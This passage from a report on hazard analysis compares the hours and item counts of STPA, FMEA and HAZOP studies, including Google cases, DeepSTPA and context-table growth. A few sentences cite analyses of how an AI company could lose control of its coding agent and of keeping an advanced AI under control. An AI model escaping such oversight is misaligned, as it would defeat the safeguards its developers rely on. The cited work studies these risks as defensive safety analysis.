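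Most other effort figures count only the time until the analysts finished their list. Google's 26 or 27 hours also include later work, but on a smaller share of the system. Klein estimates that the group analysed only about 20% of the control structure. At the same rate, the whole structure would take around 135 hours, or more than three weeks of full-time work for one person. That figure could be too high, because the team would not have to learn the basics of the system again, or too low, if the parts it skipped were more complicated.

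Klein says that Google's engineers rarely have time to complete an STPA, usually because they find so much in the first 20%. His colleague Jeffrey Snover contrasts this with the approach at MIT, where Leveson developed the method. He says that designers of a nuclear plant have to deal with every problem, but that this doesn't work for commercial software. The road-closure team wanted to avoid losing users' trust, the purpose of the service and the company's good name. A team analysing an insulin pump would find it much harder to justify stopping after a fifth of the control structure, so it couldn't use 27 hours as a budget.

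### Fifty hours and "engineer-weeks"

*STPA for program management* (Ram and Holthaus, 2025) describes a second analysis at Google, this time of an organisation rather than a piece of software. It examined a programme that selects courses and other material to teach the company's staff about generative AI. The analysis did not cover an AI model or its training data.

Two facilitators and the programme's owner each spent about an hour a week on the analysis for about four months. Ram and Holthaus give a total of about 50 hours, which matches three people working an hour a week for 17 weeks, so the figure counts everyone's time.

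The control structure had five boxes: the company's leaders, the team that selected the material, representatives from each division, the teams that make Google's products, and the material itself. The analysts found that some divisions took little part and that their representatives had too much content and too little support. Nobody knew what effect the training was having. The analysts recommended stronger backing from leaders and better reports on progress.

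Ram and Holthaus call the analysis accurate but "not exhaustive", and they don't count the unsafe control actions. Many of the problems in the machine-learning cases also involved missing feedback or late decisions between teams. The case suggests that even a partial analysis of such a small organisation can take more than a working week of one person's time.

Google has put more work into analysing larger systems. In an article for USENIX, an association of computing professionals, Google engineers write that they have analysed some of the company's most complex systems with "engineer-weeks of work per analysis", which they consider relatively little effort. An engineer-week is about 40 person-hours, but the article doesn't give the number of weeks or the team sizes.

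The engineers also report finding hundreds of scenarios that could lead to losses, but they don't make clear whether that is per analysis or in total, which affects any estimate of the effort needed to find each one. They fixed some of the problems with quick patches and others through carefully planned engineering, but the article doesn't show whether the engineer-weeks include any of that work.

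One example in the article shows why finding a scenario can take time. Google had a program that reduced the computing resources reserved for a service when the service wasn't using them. In 2021 this program received a figure for one important service's resource use that was far too low. It scheduled a cut, waited several weeks as a precaution, during which nobody received a warning, and then made the cut, causing a major outage. The program had worked as designed. To see the danger in advance, an analyst would have had to trace how other programs collected and added up these figures, and then ask who would find out if they were wrong.

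The engineers say AI is now central to almost every product Google builds, but they don't identify which of the analysed systems contained machine learning. Their figure therefore doesn't show whether machine learning increased the effort of the analysis.

All of these figures come from Google employees describing their own work, and most of those employees also run or teach STPA at the company. Thomas, who presented the road-closure result with two of them, co-wrote the STPA handbook. They chose which analyses to present, and would probably have left out one that took months and found little. The road-closure hours are specific and agree to within an hour, so they are probably about right for that case, but they may be lower than Google's average.

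### Training at Google

The 27 and 50 hours also exclude the time needed to learn STPA, because experienced facilitators led both analyses. Holthaus's *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* describes how Google has tried to train more facilitators since 2021, when 40 employees took its first class.

One early course was a two-day workshop that taught only the control structure. Each of the seven participants in the first group brought a different software system, and the instructors struggled to learn enough about each one to give useful advice. Participants made a good start, but two days weren't enough for them to learn how much detail to include.

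Google then developed a three-day workshop that covered all the steps of STPA. The first one filled within days, but only about half of the registrants came. Attendees enjoyed it, but most never tried the method on their own systems.

Training therefore takes many hours for each analysis it leads to. Three eight-hour days take 24 person-hours per participant, almost as many as the entire road-closure project. Holthaus writes only that most participants did not go on to carry out an STPA. If, for illustration, one in four did, the company would spend 96 hours of participants' time for each new analyst, plus the instructors' time.

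Google has responded by offering 30- and 60-minute tutorials, so that only the most interested people sign up for the workshop. It is also preparing a recorded course in which employees analyse their own system. If this works, some of the training time will count towards a real analysis, and an expert who joins later will have less to do.

### Comparing the figures

The table below brings together the analyses from this section. The time is what the analysts reported, without the estimates for interviews and meetings.

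| System | Method | People | Reported time | Scope | Items found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-to-image: training data | FMEA | 1 lead analyst, 3 reviewers | 10–12 hours | Six filtering steps | 22 failure modes |
| Text-to-image: training data | STPA | 1 lead analyst, 3 reviewers | 10–12 hours | Four of six control actions | 22 unsafe control actions |
| Text-to-image: combining models | STPA | 1 lead analyst, 3 reviewers | 10–12 hours | Image model and two filters | 16 unsafe control actions |
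| Text-to-image: use | STPA | 1 lead analyst, 3 reviewers | 10–12 hours | A filmmaker working for a client | 9 unsafe control actions |
| Sepsis warning | STPA | 1 lead analyst, 2 experts, 2 advisers | No hours given | Data, model and use on the ward | 9, 12 and 12 unsafe control actions |
| Insulin dosing | STPA | 1 lead analyst, 2 researchers | Seven or eight months of meetings, no hours given | Device, learning software and patient care | 17 unsafe control actions for the device; no totals for the rest |
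| Google Maps road closures (no machine learning described) | STPA | 5 engineers | 26–27 hours, including fixes | About 20% of the control structure | 7 design flaws |
| Google's staff training on AI (no model analysed) | STPA | 2 facilitators, 1 programme owner | About 50 hours | One programme, not exhaustive | No count given |
| Google's complex systems (machine learning not specified) | STPA | Not given | "Engineer-weeks" per analysis | Not given | Hundreds of scenarios, possibly across all analyses |

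The text-to-image system is the only one in the table that definitely contains machine learning and has its analysis effort given in hours. Those hours all come from one person's estimate. None of the analyses used HAZOP.

The items in the last column differ too much for hours per item to be a meaningful comparison. An unsafe control action is a possibility that someone still has to investigate, and several may have the same cause. The seven flaws in the road-closure program were specific mistakes in a design document, and the engineers corrected them. They took nearly four hours each, about eight times as long as the entries for the training data, but the team got much more useful results for its time.

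The figures also can't show whether a machine-learning system takes more or less effort to analyze than a chemical plant, because they cover different amounts of work. The DOE handbook's 96 to 264 person-hours for a small HAZOP cover a whole team and a more complete study, while the text-to-image figure covers one analyst working on one part of a system.

A rough adjustment brings them closer together. Rismani and colleagues recommend that a team from different disciplines carry out the analysis. If four people each spent the 30 to 36 hours that one analyst spent on the three text-to-image STPAs, they would use 120 to 144 person-hours. Adding the 43 to 88 hours of interviews and workshops would bring the total to about 160 to 230 person-hours.

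That is within the range for a small HAZOP. Specialists on the team could save time by answering some of the questions that the researchers had to ask in interviews, but discussions among four people could take longer than one person's work. The estimate excludes training and independent review and allows for only a brief search for loss scenarios. A company that needed a complete analysis for a regulator should expect it to take more effort.

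## How does the number of failure modes or unsafe control actions grow with the system?

The published hours cover such different scopes that a team can't simply scale them to fit its own system. Instead, it can calculate the number of items in its analysis and estimate the minutes needed for each. For FMEA and HAZOP, one multiplication gives the number of items. STPA involves three separate counts that grow at different rates, and people who disagree about whether it is practical for large systems are often talking about different counts.

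Unless they come from a named study, the system sizes and times in the calculations below are invented for illustration.

### FMEA and HAZOP

An FMEA has one row for each failure mode of each component:

*rows = components × failure modes per component*

An FMEA of 50 components with three failure modes each needs 150 rows, and an FMEA of 100 such components needs 300. At ten minutes a row, 150 rows take 25 hours of meetings. The FMEA of the training data for a text-to-image system fits this pattern, with 22 failure modes for six filtering steps, or nearly four per step.

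The number is much larger if the team also considers two failures at once, such as a radar that reports the wrong distance while a brake valve sticks. Fifty components form 1,225 pairs. With three failure modes per component, each pair has nine combinations, for a total of 11,025. At one minute each, analyzing them would take about 184 hours. Doubling the number of components roughly quadruples the number of combinations, to 44,550. For three simultaneous failures, the original 50 components have 529,200 combinations.

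FMEA teams therefore normally examine one failure at a time. This avoids most of the work of examining combinations, but it can miss cases in which a part fails together with its backup. Finding those cases usually takes less work with fault tree analysis, because the analyst follows only the combinations that lead to the accident.

The formula for HAZOP has three factors:

*deviations = sections × parameters × guide words*

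With 20 sections, four parameters and seven guide words, a team has 560 deviations to discuss. At five minutes each, that takes about 47 hours, or 280 person-hours for six people. DOE's estimates imply 240 to 960 person-hours of meetings for a large process, so 280 is near the low end. Some of the 560 deviations make no sense ("reverse temperature", for example) and take no time, but a deviation with several causes can take much longer than five minutes.

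Doubling the number of sections doubles the hours. The paper on HAZOP–UML warns of a combinatorial explosion, which happens when several factors grow together. If the team doubled all three factors, it would have 4,480 deviations and spend 2,240 person-hours on them. Dividing the same plant into 40 sections instead of 20 also doubles the number of deviations.

### The three counts in STPA

In the simplest STPA count, each control action can be unsafe in four ways, so a system with 20 control actions has 80 combinations to consider, and one with 40 has 160.

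The team considers each of these combinations and may find fewer or more unsafe control actions than there are combinations. *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles* (2026) lists three for a braking command: the vehicle brakes abruptly, doesn't brake, or brakes too late. The entry for the fourth type, wrong duration, is "N/A".

By contrast, Thomas (2013), in his doctoral thesis *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, finds six unsafe control actions for a single command to open a train's doors. Three of them involve opening the doors when doing so is hazardous, such as when the train is moving or stopped away from a platform.

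Some analysts use more than four types. *Safety Analysis Approaches for Automotive Electronic Control Systems* (Van Eikema Hommes, 2015) describes US government research that used six guide words for each control action. With 20 control actions, this would give 120 questions instead of 80, but the count still grows linearly with the number of control actions.

The second count is the number of rows in the context tables. As *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models* (2024) explains, the analyst makes a separate table for each control action. A full table has a row for every combination of conditions, so the number of rows is the product of the numbers of values:

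*rows = values of condition 1 × values of condition 2 × … × values of the last condition*

For the command to brake at full power, the emergency braking team might choose these conditions:

| Condition | Possible values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Object ahead | Pedestrian, harmless object | 2 |
| Time to collision | Over four seconds, two to four, under two | 3 |
| Driver | Not reacting, braking, steering away | 3 |
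| Road | Dry, slippery | 2 |

The table has 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 36 rows. Four of them might look like this:

| Object ahead | Time to collision | Driver | Road | Hazardous to brake? | Hazardous not to brake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | Under two seconds | Not reacting | Dry | No | Yes |
| Harmless object | Under two seconds | Not reacting | Dry | Yes, ghost braking | No |
| Pedestrian | Under two seconds | Steering away | Slippery | Yes, the car may skid | Yes, the car may still hit the pedestrian |
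| Pedestrian | Over four seconds | Not reacting | Dry | Depends on the traffic behind | No |

The third row is hazardous either way, so the designers would have to change something other than the brake command. The last row shows how tables grow. The team can't fill it in without knowing whether another car is following, so it adds a condition with three values: no car behind, a car far behind and a car close behind. Every existing row then splits into three, which brings the table to 108 rows.

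Thomas's tables also have columns for commands that come too early or too late, which makes four judgements per row. At one minute per judgement, the 36-row table takes 2.4 hours, or about seven person-hours for three people, and the 108-row table takes about 22 person-hours. If the system had 14 control actions, each with a table like this, the extra condition would raise the total from about 100 person-hours to about 300, as much as the entire STPA of the manufacturing process described by Leveson and Thomas.

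The number of loss scenarios, the third count, depends on how many explanations the team looks for. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, consider four types of scenario for each unsafe control action. A small system with 20 control actions could then have 80 unsafe control actions and 320 scenarios. *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024), a German study of automated driving, covers only one hazard but has a large number of scenarios, which it attributes to the different types of cause that STPA distinguishes.

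*Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (Abdulkhaleq, Wagner and colleagues, 2017) reports an STPA of a fully automated car at the supplier Continental. The analysis produced 27 unsafe control actions and 129 unsafe scenarios, an average of 4.8 scenarios per unsafe control action.

An average can hide large differences in how much analysis each unsafe control action needs. Stoll's (2020) master's thesis on an aircraft of the German Aerospace Center, *A System Safety Assessment of an Unmanned, Solar-Powered Stratospheric Aircraft*, lists unsafe control actions for the start of a flight, before and after takeoff, in tables that fill 13 pages. The loss scenarios for only the first six fill about 20 pages, with six pages for the first unsafe control action and less than one for the third. These scenarios cover only the reasons why an unsafe control action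 would occur, and leave out cases in which the aircraft doesn't carry out a safe control action. A team that estimates its work from the number of unsafe control actions could therefore seriously underestimate the last step of STPA.

### Is the growth exponential?

Raeisdanaei and colleagues, who built a software tool for STPA, write that "the number of artifacts has the potential to grow exponentially". They use "artifacts" to mean entries such as unsafe control actions and loss scenarios. Growth is exponential if each equal step multiplies the total by the same factor.

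Their own example doesn't support this. Each control action leads to four unsafe control actions, and each of those leads to four scenarios, so each control action has 16 scenarios. Twenty control actions give 320 scenarios, 40 give 640 and 60 give 960. The total is large for such a small system, but it grows in proportion to the number of control actions.

The count could grow faster than the number of components. If each of the example's five components could send one command to every other component, there would be 20 control actions (5 × 4). Ten components would have 90, and the number of scenarios would rise from 320 to 1,440. This growth is roughly quadratic, so doubling the components multiplies the count by a little more than four. Most control structures would grow more slowly, because they are hierarchies in which a controller commands only a few things below it.

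*Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026) gives a formula that produces even larger numbers. The method in this paper uses a language model to list how an unsafe state in a sensor, controller or actuator (a part that carries out a command, such as a brake) can spread to the parts after it. With *S* sensors, *C* controllers and *A* actuators, the total is:

*4 × (A + C × A + S × C × A)*

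Two of each give 56 entries, four of each give 336 and eight of each give 2,336. The formula assumes that every sensor connects to every controller and every controller to every actuator. It also counts a faulty sensor as an unsafe control action, whereas a standard STPA would treat it as part of a loss scenario. Even so, the growth is cubic at most, which is eventually slower than exponential. Doubling the number of every component multiplies the total by six or seven in these examples, and always by less than eight.

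In *STPD*, which proposes an extension of STPA, Harel (2026) argues that the number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of system variables, and that nobody can analyse them all. Harel is right about the growth rate. Ten variables with two values each have 1,024 combinations, and 20 have more than a million.

However, STPA doesn't require a team to list every state of the system. A context table includes only the conditions that matter for one control action, and teams can do an STPA without writing full tables. Harel's argument therefore applies to a team that tries to cover every combination of a long list of conditions. It doesn't show that the number of unsafe control actions must grow exponentially as the system gains commands.

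Thomas's thesis shows how quickly the tables can grow. One example is a valve in a nuclear power plant that shuts off the steam from a steam generator. Whether it is safe to close the valve depends on four conditions: whether a tube in the generator has ruptured, whether the water supply pipe is leaking, whether the steam pipe is leaking, and whether other systems can provide enough cooling. Each condition has two values, so the table has 16 rows.

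The analyst has to make four judgements for each of the 16 rows, or 64 in total. In seven of the rows, both closing the valve and leaving it open are hazardous, because there is a leak or rupture and the other cooling is inadequate. Thomas summarises the results in six unsafe control actions. Much of the work on a context table therefore doesn't appear in the final count of unsafe control actions.

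A person can check 16 rows but can still make mistakes. In the printed table for leaving the valve open, the ninth row repeats the conditions of the first because it lists the other cooling systems as "Adequate" where the pattern requires "Inadequate".

The train door example shows the effect of adding detail. Thomas uses four conditions to decide when not opening the doors is hazardous: whether the train is moving, whether it is at a platform, whether there is an emergency and whether someone is in the doorway. These also give 16 combinations. He then replaces the conditions with the sensor readings that determine them. For example, three speed sensors report whether the train is moving, and an emergency can mean fire, smoke or toxic gas.

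The detailed table has ten readings with two possible values each, which makes 1,024 rows. Thomas prints only the beginning and writes that it would be unreasonable to ask engineers to read and analyse the table. He also lists two separate sensors for fire and two for smoke, and including them individually would raise the count to 12 readings and 4,096 rows. The train and its commands are the same throughout, so the extra rows come only from the added detail.

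The number of rows in a full context table grows exponentially with the number of conditions. The total number of rows grows only linearly with the number of control actions if each has about the same number of conditions. Twenty control actions with 36 rows each have 720 rows in total, and 40 have 1,440. Adding five conditions with three values each to the original 20 tables would bring the total to 174,960 rows.

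Whether the analysis of a larger system becomes unmanageable depends on how the system's parts are connected. If a car gains an automatic window with a few conditions of its own, the team adds a small table. But if the brake command must also account for messages from other cars, the state of the battery and a second automatic driving system, the rows in its existing table multiply. Teams can shrink such tables, for example by combining rows with the same answer, but they have to know which conditions they can safely ignore.

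### What machine learning adds

Machine learning adds items to a hazard analysis when the analysis covers the model's development. The HAZOP of an underwater robot had 11 sections, but an analysis of the robot in operation would include only three of them. With four parameters per section and seven guide words, the number of deviations would rise from 84 for three sections to 308 for all 11.

The most detailed proposal for STPA is DeepSTPA, an extended version by Qi and colleagues. It adds control actions for four stages of the model's life cycle (data preparation, training, evaluation and deployment) and for the layers of the neural network.

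Their braking system, unlike the pedestrian detector of Borg and colleagues, uses reinforcement learning in simulated traffic. At each moment, a network estimates the future reward of every possible action and chooses the action with the highest estimate. The developers prepare simulated scenarios and define the rewards and penalties, rather than collecting and labelling pictures.

Qi and colleagues started from a published STPA of an automatic braking system with sensors, a controller and actuators. They then added the developers and the inside of the network, and gave five examples of unsafe control actions:

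| Where it arises | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Preparing the simulation | The developer defines the reward incompletely |
| Training | The developer chooses the wrong training settings |
| Operation | The braking component does not provide the correct signal |
| A layer that extracts features | The layer examines the input in areas or steps that are too large, so it extracts too little information |
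| The network's output | The estimated reward of the chosen action differs from the true maximum |

An ordinary STPA of the running car would find only the operational problem of the incorrect signal. The developer's two mistakes are new entries because the original control structure did not include a developer. An incomplete reward might, for instance, leave out a secondary goal, and the trained system would then perform badly on the road.

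The two entries from inside the network are less clearly new. They explain why the braking component sends the wrong signal, so an analyst could record them as loss scenarios for that unsafe control action. DeepSTPA is useful because it leads the analyst to look for them, but part of the increase in unsafe control actions comes from reclassifying loss scenarios.

DeepSTPA also adds four narrower labels for commands that are hazardous when given: "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete" and "perturbed". If an analyst considers these separately instead of as one type, the usual four types of unsafe control action become seven.

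Qi and colleagues do not give the total number of entries, so the increase in their case study is unknown. A rough example shows how large it could be. Suppose a braking system has ten control actions in operation. An ordinary STPA has four questions about each, or 40 in total. The team then adds three control actions for each of the four development stages and one for each of ten layers, which brings the number of control actions to 32. With seven questions about each, the total is 224, more than five times as many.

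This growth is still linear, so ten more layers would add 70 questions, but they could be unusually hard to answer. An engineer can say when a brake command is dangerous, but the numbers one layer passes to the next often have no obvious meaning to a person. Qi and colleagues list four possible causes for the error in estimated reward and say that a more complete list would require experts in this type of learning. Their rating of "high" time and cost for DeepSTPA is therefore plausible.

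Machine learning can also make context tables larger. A detector may miss pedestrians at night, in fog or when a parked car partly hides them. If the team adds variables for lighting (three values), weather (three) and pedestrian visibility (two), the table grows from 36 rows to 648.

The team could avoid most of this increase by keeping conditions such as lighting out of the context table, which would then stay at 36 rows. The car needs to brake for a pedestrian both in daylight and at night, so lighting usually doesn't change whether the brake command is safe. It changes how likely the detector is to miss the person, which belongs in the loss scenarios. The team still has to decide which combinations of darkness, fog and parked cars to investigate there. With a general-purpose model, the team may not even be able to list the relevant conditions, because people keep finding new uses for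 the model.

### What published analyses have counted

The table below includes published analyses of a single command, several vehicles and an entire company. If the size of the system largely determined the count, analyses of larger systems should contain more controllers and unsafe control actions. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

| System and source | Controllers | Control actions | Unsafe control actions | Loss scenarios | What the count covers |
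|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train doors, Thomas | 1 | 1 of 4 | 6 | – | "Open doors" only |
| Nuclear steam valve, Thomas | 5 | 1 | 6 | – | "Close valve" only |
| Collision avoidance in a car, Sulaman and colleagues | 3 | 14, including other events | 22, listed as hazards | – | The running system |
| Highway pilot, Yang and colleagues | 2 of 3 | 24 control flows | 10 | – | Partial list of unsafe control actions |
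| Fully automated car, Abdulkhaleq and colleagues | – | – | 27 | 129 | The car's overall architecture |
| Automatic braking with a learned controller, Qi and colleagues | – | – | 5 | 4, for one of the 5 | Examples only |
| Text-to-image training data, *Beyond the ML Model* | 3 | 4 of 6 | 22 | – | Filtering the data |
| Sepsis warning, Rismani and colleagues | 3 | – | 9 | – | Preparing the data |
| Insulin dosing, Rismani and colleagues | – | – | 17 | 7 | The device, with an initial list of scenarios |
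| AI company's coding agent, Carlucci and colleagues | 3 | – | – | – | Use inside the company, at a deliberately general level |

The counts show no clear trend with system size. The fully automated car has 27 unsafe control actions, and the filtering of training data for an image generator has 22. A single command to open a train's doors has six, which is more than half the number in the partial list for a car that drives itself on the highway.

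The number of controllers is also a poor measure of a system's size. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) analyses how a company developing advanced AI might lose control of an agent that writes its code. The control structure has three controllers: the safety and security team, a software engineer and the agent. The diagram for preparing a hospital's sepsis data also has three.

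Carlucci and colleagues chose this level on purpose because, they write, a full model of the company's monitoring, code review, access controls and other safeguards would be too dense for an exploratory study. They also expect other analysts working from the same sources to draw different control structures and find different hazards. In the same paper, they use a related method to examine the company's published safety rules. For that purpose, they model the same generic company's control structure in much more detail, with 21 rows.

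The highway pilot shows how much the wording matters. In *Identifying Effective STPA Control Structures to Characterize SOTIF Areas 1,2,3, and 4*, Yang, Di and colleagues divide the driving software into three controllers, one to set the goal of the trip, one to plan manoeuvres and one to follow the planned path. They call the manoeuvre planner the most critical for safety but leave it out of their count of 24 control flows.

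The first of their ten unsafe control actions is that the software doesn't provide steering or speed control during cruise control, or provides it incorrectly. Another analyst could split this into four entries: no steering, wrong steering, no speed control and wrong speed control. Splitting the whole list this way would make it much longer without adding information about the car.

Analysts also record similar findings at different steps of the analysis. Abdulkhaleq and colleagues list 176 hazards for their automated car, far more than the seven to ten that Leveson and Thomas recommend. One of the 176 is that the car receives wrong data about its surroundings, which another team might record as a cause in a loss scenario. Carlucci and colleagues list only eight hazards for an entire company. Comparing only the numbers of unsafe control actions does not reveal this difference.

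The number of safety requirements varies widely even within one research programme. The US road safety agency NHTSA commissioned studies that used HAZOP, FMEA and STPA on different car systems. *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (Becker, Yount and colleagues, 2018) derived five safety goals and 73 safety requirements for a system that keeps a car in its lane. The study of accelerator and throttle controls, summarised in NHTSA's *Research & Evaluation*, also has five safety goals but 204 requirements.

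The throttle controls produced nearly three times as many requirements as lane centring, although they take over less of the driver's task. According to Van Eikema Hommes, the throttle project planned to cover seven types of propulsion, from petrol engines to fuel cells, which may explain part of the difference. Analysts can also write one broad requirement or several narrow ones for the same problem, so the number of requirements isn't a reliable measure of complexity either.

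The ratios between the counts vary just as much. There are six unsafe control actions per command for the train doors, five and a half for the image data and fewer than two for the collision avoidance system. The automated car has nearly five scenarios for each unsafe control action, while the insulin device has seven in total for its 17 unsafe control actions. A team that estimated its own counts with the ratios from one of these studies could easily be wrong by a factor of three at each step, and by a factor of nine after two steps.

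These differences mainly reflect the level of detail the analysts chose and where they stopped. As the formulas predict, a larger system would probably still produce more entries if the same team analysed it in the same detail, but none of these studies makes that comparison.

A team can get a better estimate from its own first diagram by counting the control actions, listing the conditions for a few of them and timing one complete example, including its loss scenarios. If the braking team's first table has 36 rows and the next has 108, the team will know early that the number of control actions alone is a poor basis for its budget.

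## Which ways of limiting the analysis keep it manageable, and what can they miss?

A team that can't examine everything can look at larger parts, fewer combinations or fewer losses, or stop when its time runs out. All of these methods save work even without software, but each tends to miss a particular kind of hazard. The people who recommend them have rarely measured the hours saved, so most of the savings below are given as numbers of items.

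### Grouping components

Drawing fewer, larger boxes shortens every later stage of the analysis. In Thomas's example of new procedures for pilots, an analyst can treat "pilots execute passing maneuver" as one control action and leave its steps, such as entering data into the autopilot and talking to the copilot, for later. If the team solves a problem at the higher level, it may never need to examine the steps.

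Analysts can also group conditions. Thomas's table for a train's doors has one column for "emergency", which he defines as anything that requires passengers to leave the train. Replacing it with separate columns for fire, smoke and toxic gas would increase the table from 16 rows to 64, even though the doors have to open in all three cases.

Grouping parts into one box can hide the ways they affect each other. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2024) describes how such an interaction destroyed the Mars Polar Lander. The spacecraft's legs unfolded during the descent, as planned. The movement shook the footpads, and their sensors sent a brief touchdown signal. The computer then shut down the engines, and the lander fell to the surface at about 80 km/h. Every part had worked as specified. If an analyst had drawn the legs and sensors as one box labelled "landing gear", the diagram would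 have given no reason to ask whether the legs could disturb the sensors.

### Reducing the context table

Many rows of a context table have the same answer for the same reason. Thomas merges these rows by writing "doesn't matter" in the columns that have no effect. This reduces the 16 rows for the train doors to six. For example, keeping the doors closed while the train is moving is not hazardous, whatever the other conditions are, so one row replaces eight of the original rows.

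The 36-row table for the emergency braking system shrinks in the same way. The version below lists braking and not braking separately, because they depend on different conditions. It also combines the two shorter times to collision and treats a driver who is braking like one who is not reacting.

| Command | Object ahead | Time to collision | Driver | Road | Hazardous? | Original rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
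| Brake | Harmless object | Doesn't matter | Doesn't matter | Doesn't matter | Yes, ghost braking | 18 |
| Brake | Pedestrian | Doesn't matter | Steering away | Slippery | Yes, the car may skid | 3 |
| Brake | Pedestrian | Four seconds or less | Steering away | Dry | No | 2 |
| Brake | Pedestrian | Four seconds or less | Not steering away | Doesn't matter | No | 8 |
| Brake | Pedestrian | Over four seconds | Steering away | Dry | Depends on the traffic behind | 1 |
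| Brake | Pedestrian | Over four seconds | Not steering away | Doesn't matter | Depends on the traffic behind | 4 |
| Don't brake | Harmless object | Doesn't matter | Doesn't matter | Doesn't matter | No | 18 |
| Don't brake | Pedestrian | Over four seconds | Doesn't matter | Doesn't matter | No | 6 |
| Don't brake | Pedestrian | Four seconds or less | Doesn't matter | Doesn't matter | Yes, the car may hit the pedestrian | 12 |

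The team now makes nine judgements instead of 72, which saves about an hour at one minute each, but only if it sees the pattern before filling in the rows. If it fills in all 36 rows and merges them afterwards, only the table's readers save time.

Merging rows can hide a hazard when the controller is wrong about a condition. In one row of Thomas's detailed train door table, two speed sensors report that the train has stopped, the third reports that it is moving, and other sensors detect smoke and toxic gas. The table treats the train as moving, so it lists keeping the doors closed as not hazardous. If the third speed sensor is faulty, the passengers are trapped in a stationary train with smoke and toxic gas. The team could not find this hazard from the merged row, but it could still find it when looking for loss scenarios.

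Thomas also recommends using only a few values for each condition, as long as they cover every possibility. For example, a door can be partly open, so "open" and "closed" don't cover every state. The values in the braking table are also incomplete, because a fallen tree is neither a pedestrian nor a harmless object. Adding "other dangerous object" would bring the full table to 54 rows.

For larger tables, Thomas suggests writing rules instead of judging each row. In his nuclear example, closing the steam valve is hazardous whenever the other cooling systems are inadequate, and this one rule fills in eight of the 16 rows. He reports that a few rules have been enough for tables with hundreds of rows. He intends software to apply the rules and check them for conflicts and gaps, but a team can do this on paper for a small table. The braking team might write:

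- Braking for a harmless object is hazardous.
- Braking while the driver is steering away on a slippery road is hazardous.
- Braking for a pedestrian four seconds away or less is otherwise safe.
- Not braking for a pedestrian four seconds away or less is hazardous.
- Not braking in any other situation is safe.

These rules conflict in two of the 36 rows, where both braking and not braking are hazardous because the driver is steering around a nearby pedestrian on a slippery road. In another five rows, no rule covers braking. These are the rows where the traffic behind determines whether braking is hazardous, so the team can find the missing condition by checking for gaps.

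However, the check can't detect a rule that is too broad. The third rule classifies braking as safe even when a lorry is following closely on ice. Every row the rule covers already has an answer, so none shows up as a gap.

### Building loss scenarios from the top down

Analysts have usually looked for loss scenarios by starting from an unsafe control action and working backwards through a long list of possible causes. Thomas's newer approach starts with four broad scenarios for each unsafe control action. For "the braking controller does not give the brake command when a pedestrian is less than four seconds ahead", they would be:

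| What goes wrong | Braking example |
|---|---|
| The controller makes an unsafe decision despite correct information | The detector reports the pedestrian, but the controller doesn't brake |
| The controller receives wrong or incomplete information | The pedestrian is there, but the detector marks no one |
| The command doesn't arrive properly | The controller sends the brake command, but the brakes don't receive it |
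| The controlled process doesn't respond properly | The brakes receive the command, but the car doesn't slow down |

The team looks for a solution to each broad scenario before it investigates the causes. It goes into more detail only if it can't find one, according to an earlier version of the slides, *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios* (Thomas, 2024). It can then ask specialists why the scenario might happen, or work through a general model of how a controller interprets information and makes decisions. Thomas says asking specialists may be enough for an early design or a "lightweight STPA".

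In a real project, specialists took less than 15 minutes to suggest causes for one broad scenario. But a small system with 80 unsafe control actions has 320 broad scenarios, and discussing them all at 15 minutes each would take 80 hours. Much of the saving therefore depends on solving problems before this stage.

For the second scenario in the table, the braking team might let the radar trigger the brakes on its own when an object is very close. The team would then have less need to list all the people the detector could miss. But wet snow might cover both the camera and the radar, and the team probably wouldn't think of this unless it asked why the information was wrong.

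The Mars lander example shows a benefit and a limit of this approach. An analyst could write "the touchdown signal arrives while the lander is in the air" without knowing anything about the legs. Thomas suggests checking the signal against the radar altimeter or ignoring very short signals. He doesn't say how short, and deciding that requires finding out how long the legs shake. He also chose the example knowing why the lander had crashed, so it illustrates the method but doesn't test it.

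Thomas lists 14 applications of the approach since 2016, in fields including nuclear power, aviation, cars and software. He reports that in every one it found critical scenarios or causes that people had overlooked. It also produced less repetition than earlier attempts at STPA and worked better on extremely complex systems.

The approach takes longer to teach, and Thomas writes that it is "unclear if it takes longer to perform", although some applications took less time. He doesn't report any hours. The results on coverage are encouraging, but Thomas developed the approach himself, and people often find something new when they analyze a system a second time, whatever method they use. In a fair test, two similar teams would analyze the same system for the same amount of time, and only one would use the new approach.

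### Following only the worst losses

An STPA of a complex system such as helicopter operations can produce up to a few thousand requirements, and teams have few ways to prioritise them, according to *A Scalable Framework for the Management of STPA Requirements* (2025). Choosing fewer losses at the start reduces the work in every later step, but it also narrows what counts as a hazard. In Thomas's train example, keeping the doors closed at a platform is not hazardous if there is no emergency and nobody is in the doorway. It would become hazardous if the analysis also counted inconvenience to passengers as a loss.

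A minor loss can also lead to a serious one. Suppose the braking team considers only deaths and serious injuries, and so ignores brief, gentle braking for shadows. Drivers may find the unnecessary braking so annoying that they switch the system off, and it then can't brake for a pedestrian.

Other teams keep all the losses but investigate only some of the unsafe control actions. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) lists unsafe control actions for a published scenario about keeping an advanced AI system under control, then looks for loss scenarios for only a subset. A team could choose the subset by scoring the actions. *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA* (2025) cites a 2021 proposal to apply FMEA's risk priority numbers to STPA. Ranking at this stage reduces only the work of finding loss scenarios, and agreeing on the scores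 takes time.

On Google's podcast, Klein says that accurate probabilities are hard to get without many samples. His team instead considers how many ways a loss scenario can occur and, more importantly, how much it would cost to prevent. He suggests that 20% of the cost might remove 80% of the problems, though he doesn't present this as a measured result. A team that went by cost alone would tend to postpone expensive fixes for serious hazards. In the braking system, it would add a warning about a dirty camera before collecting thousands of pictures of people pushing bicycles, even if the lack of those pictures caused more deaths.

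### Using one method to direct another

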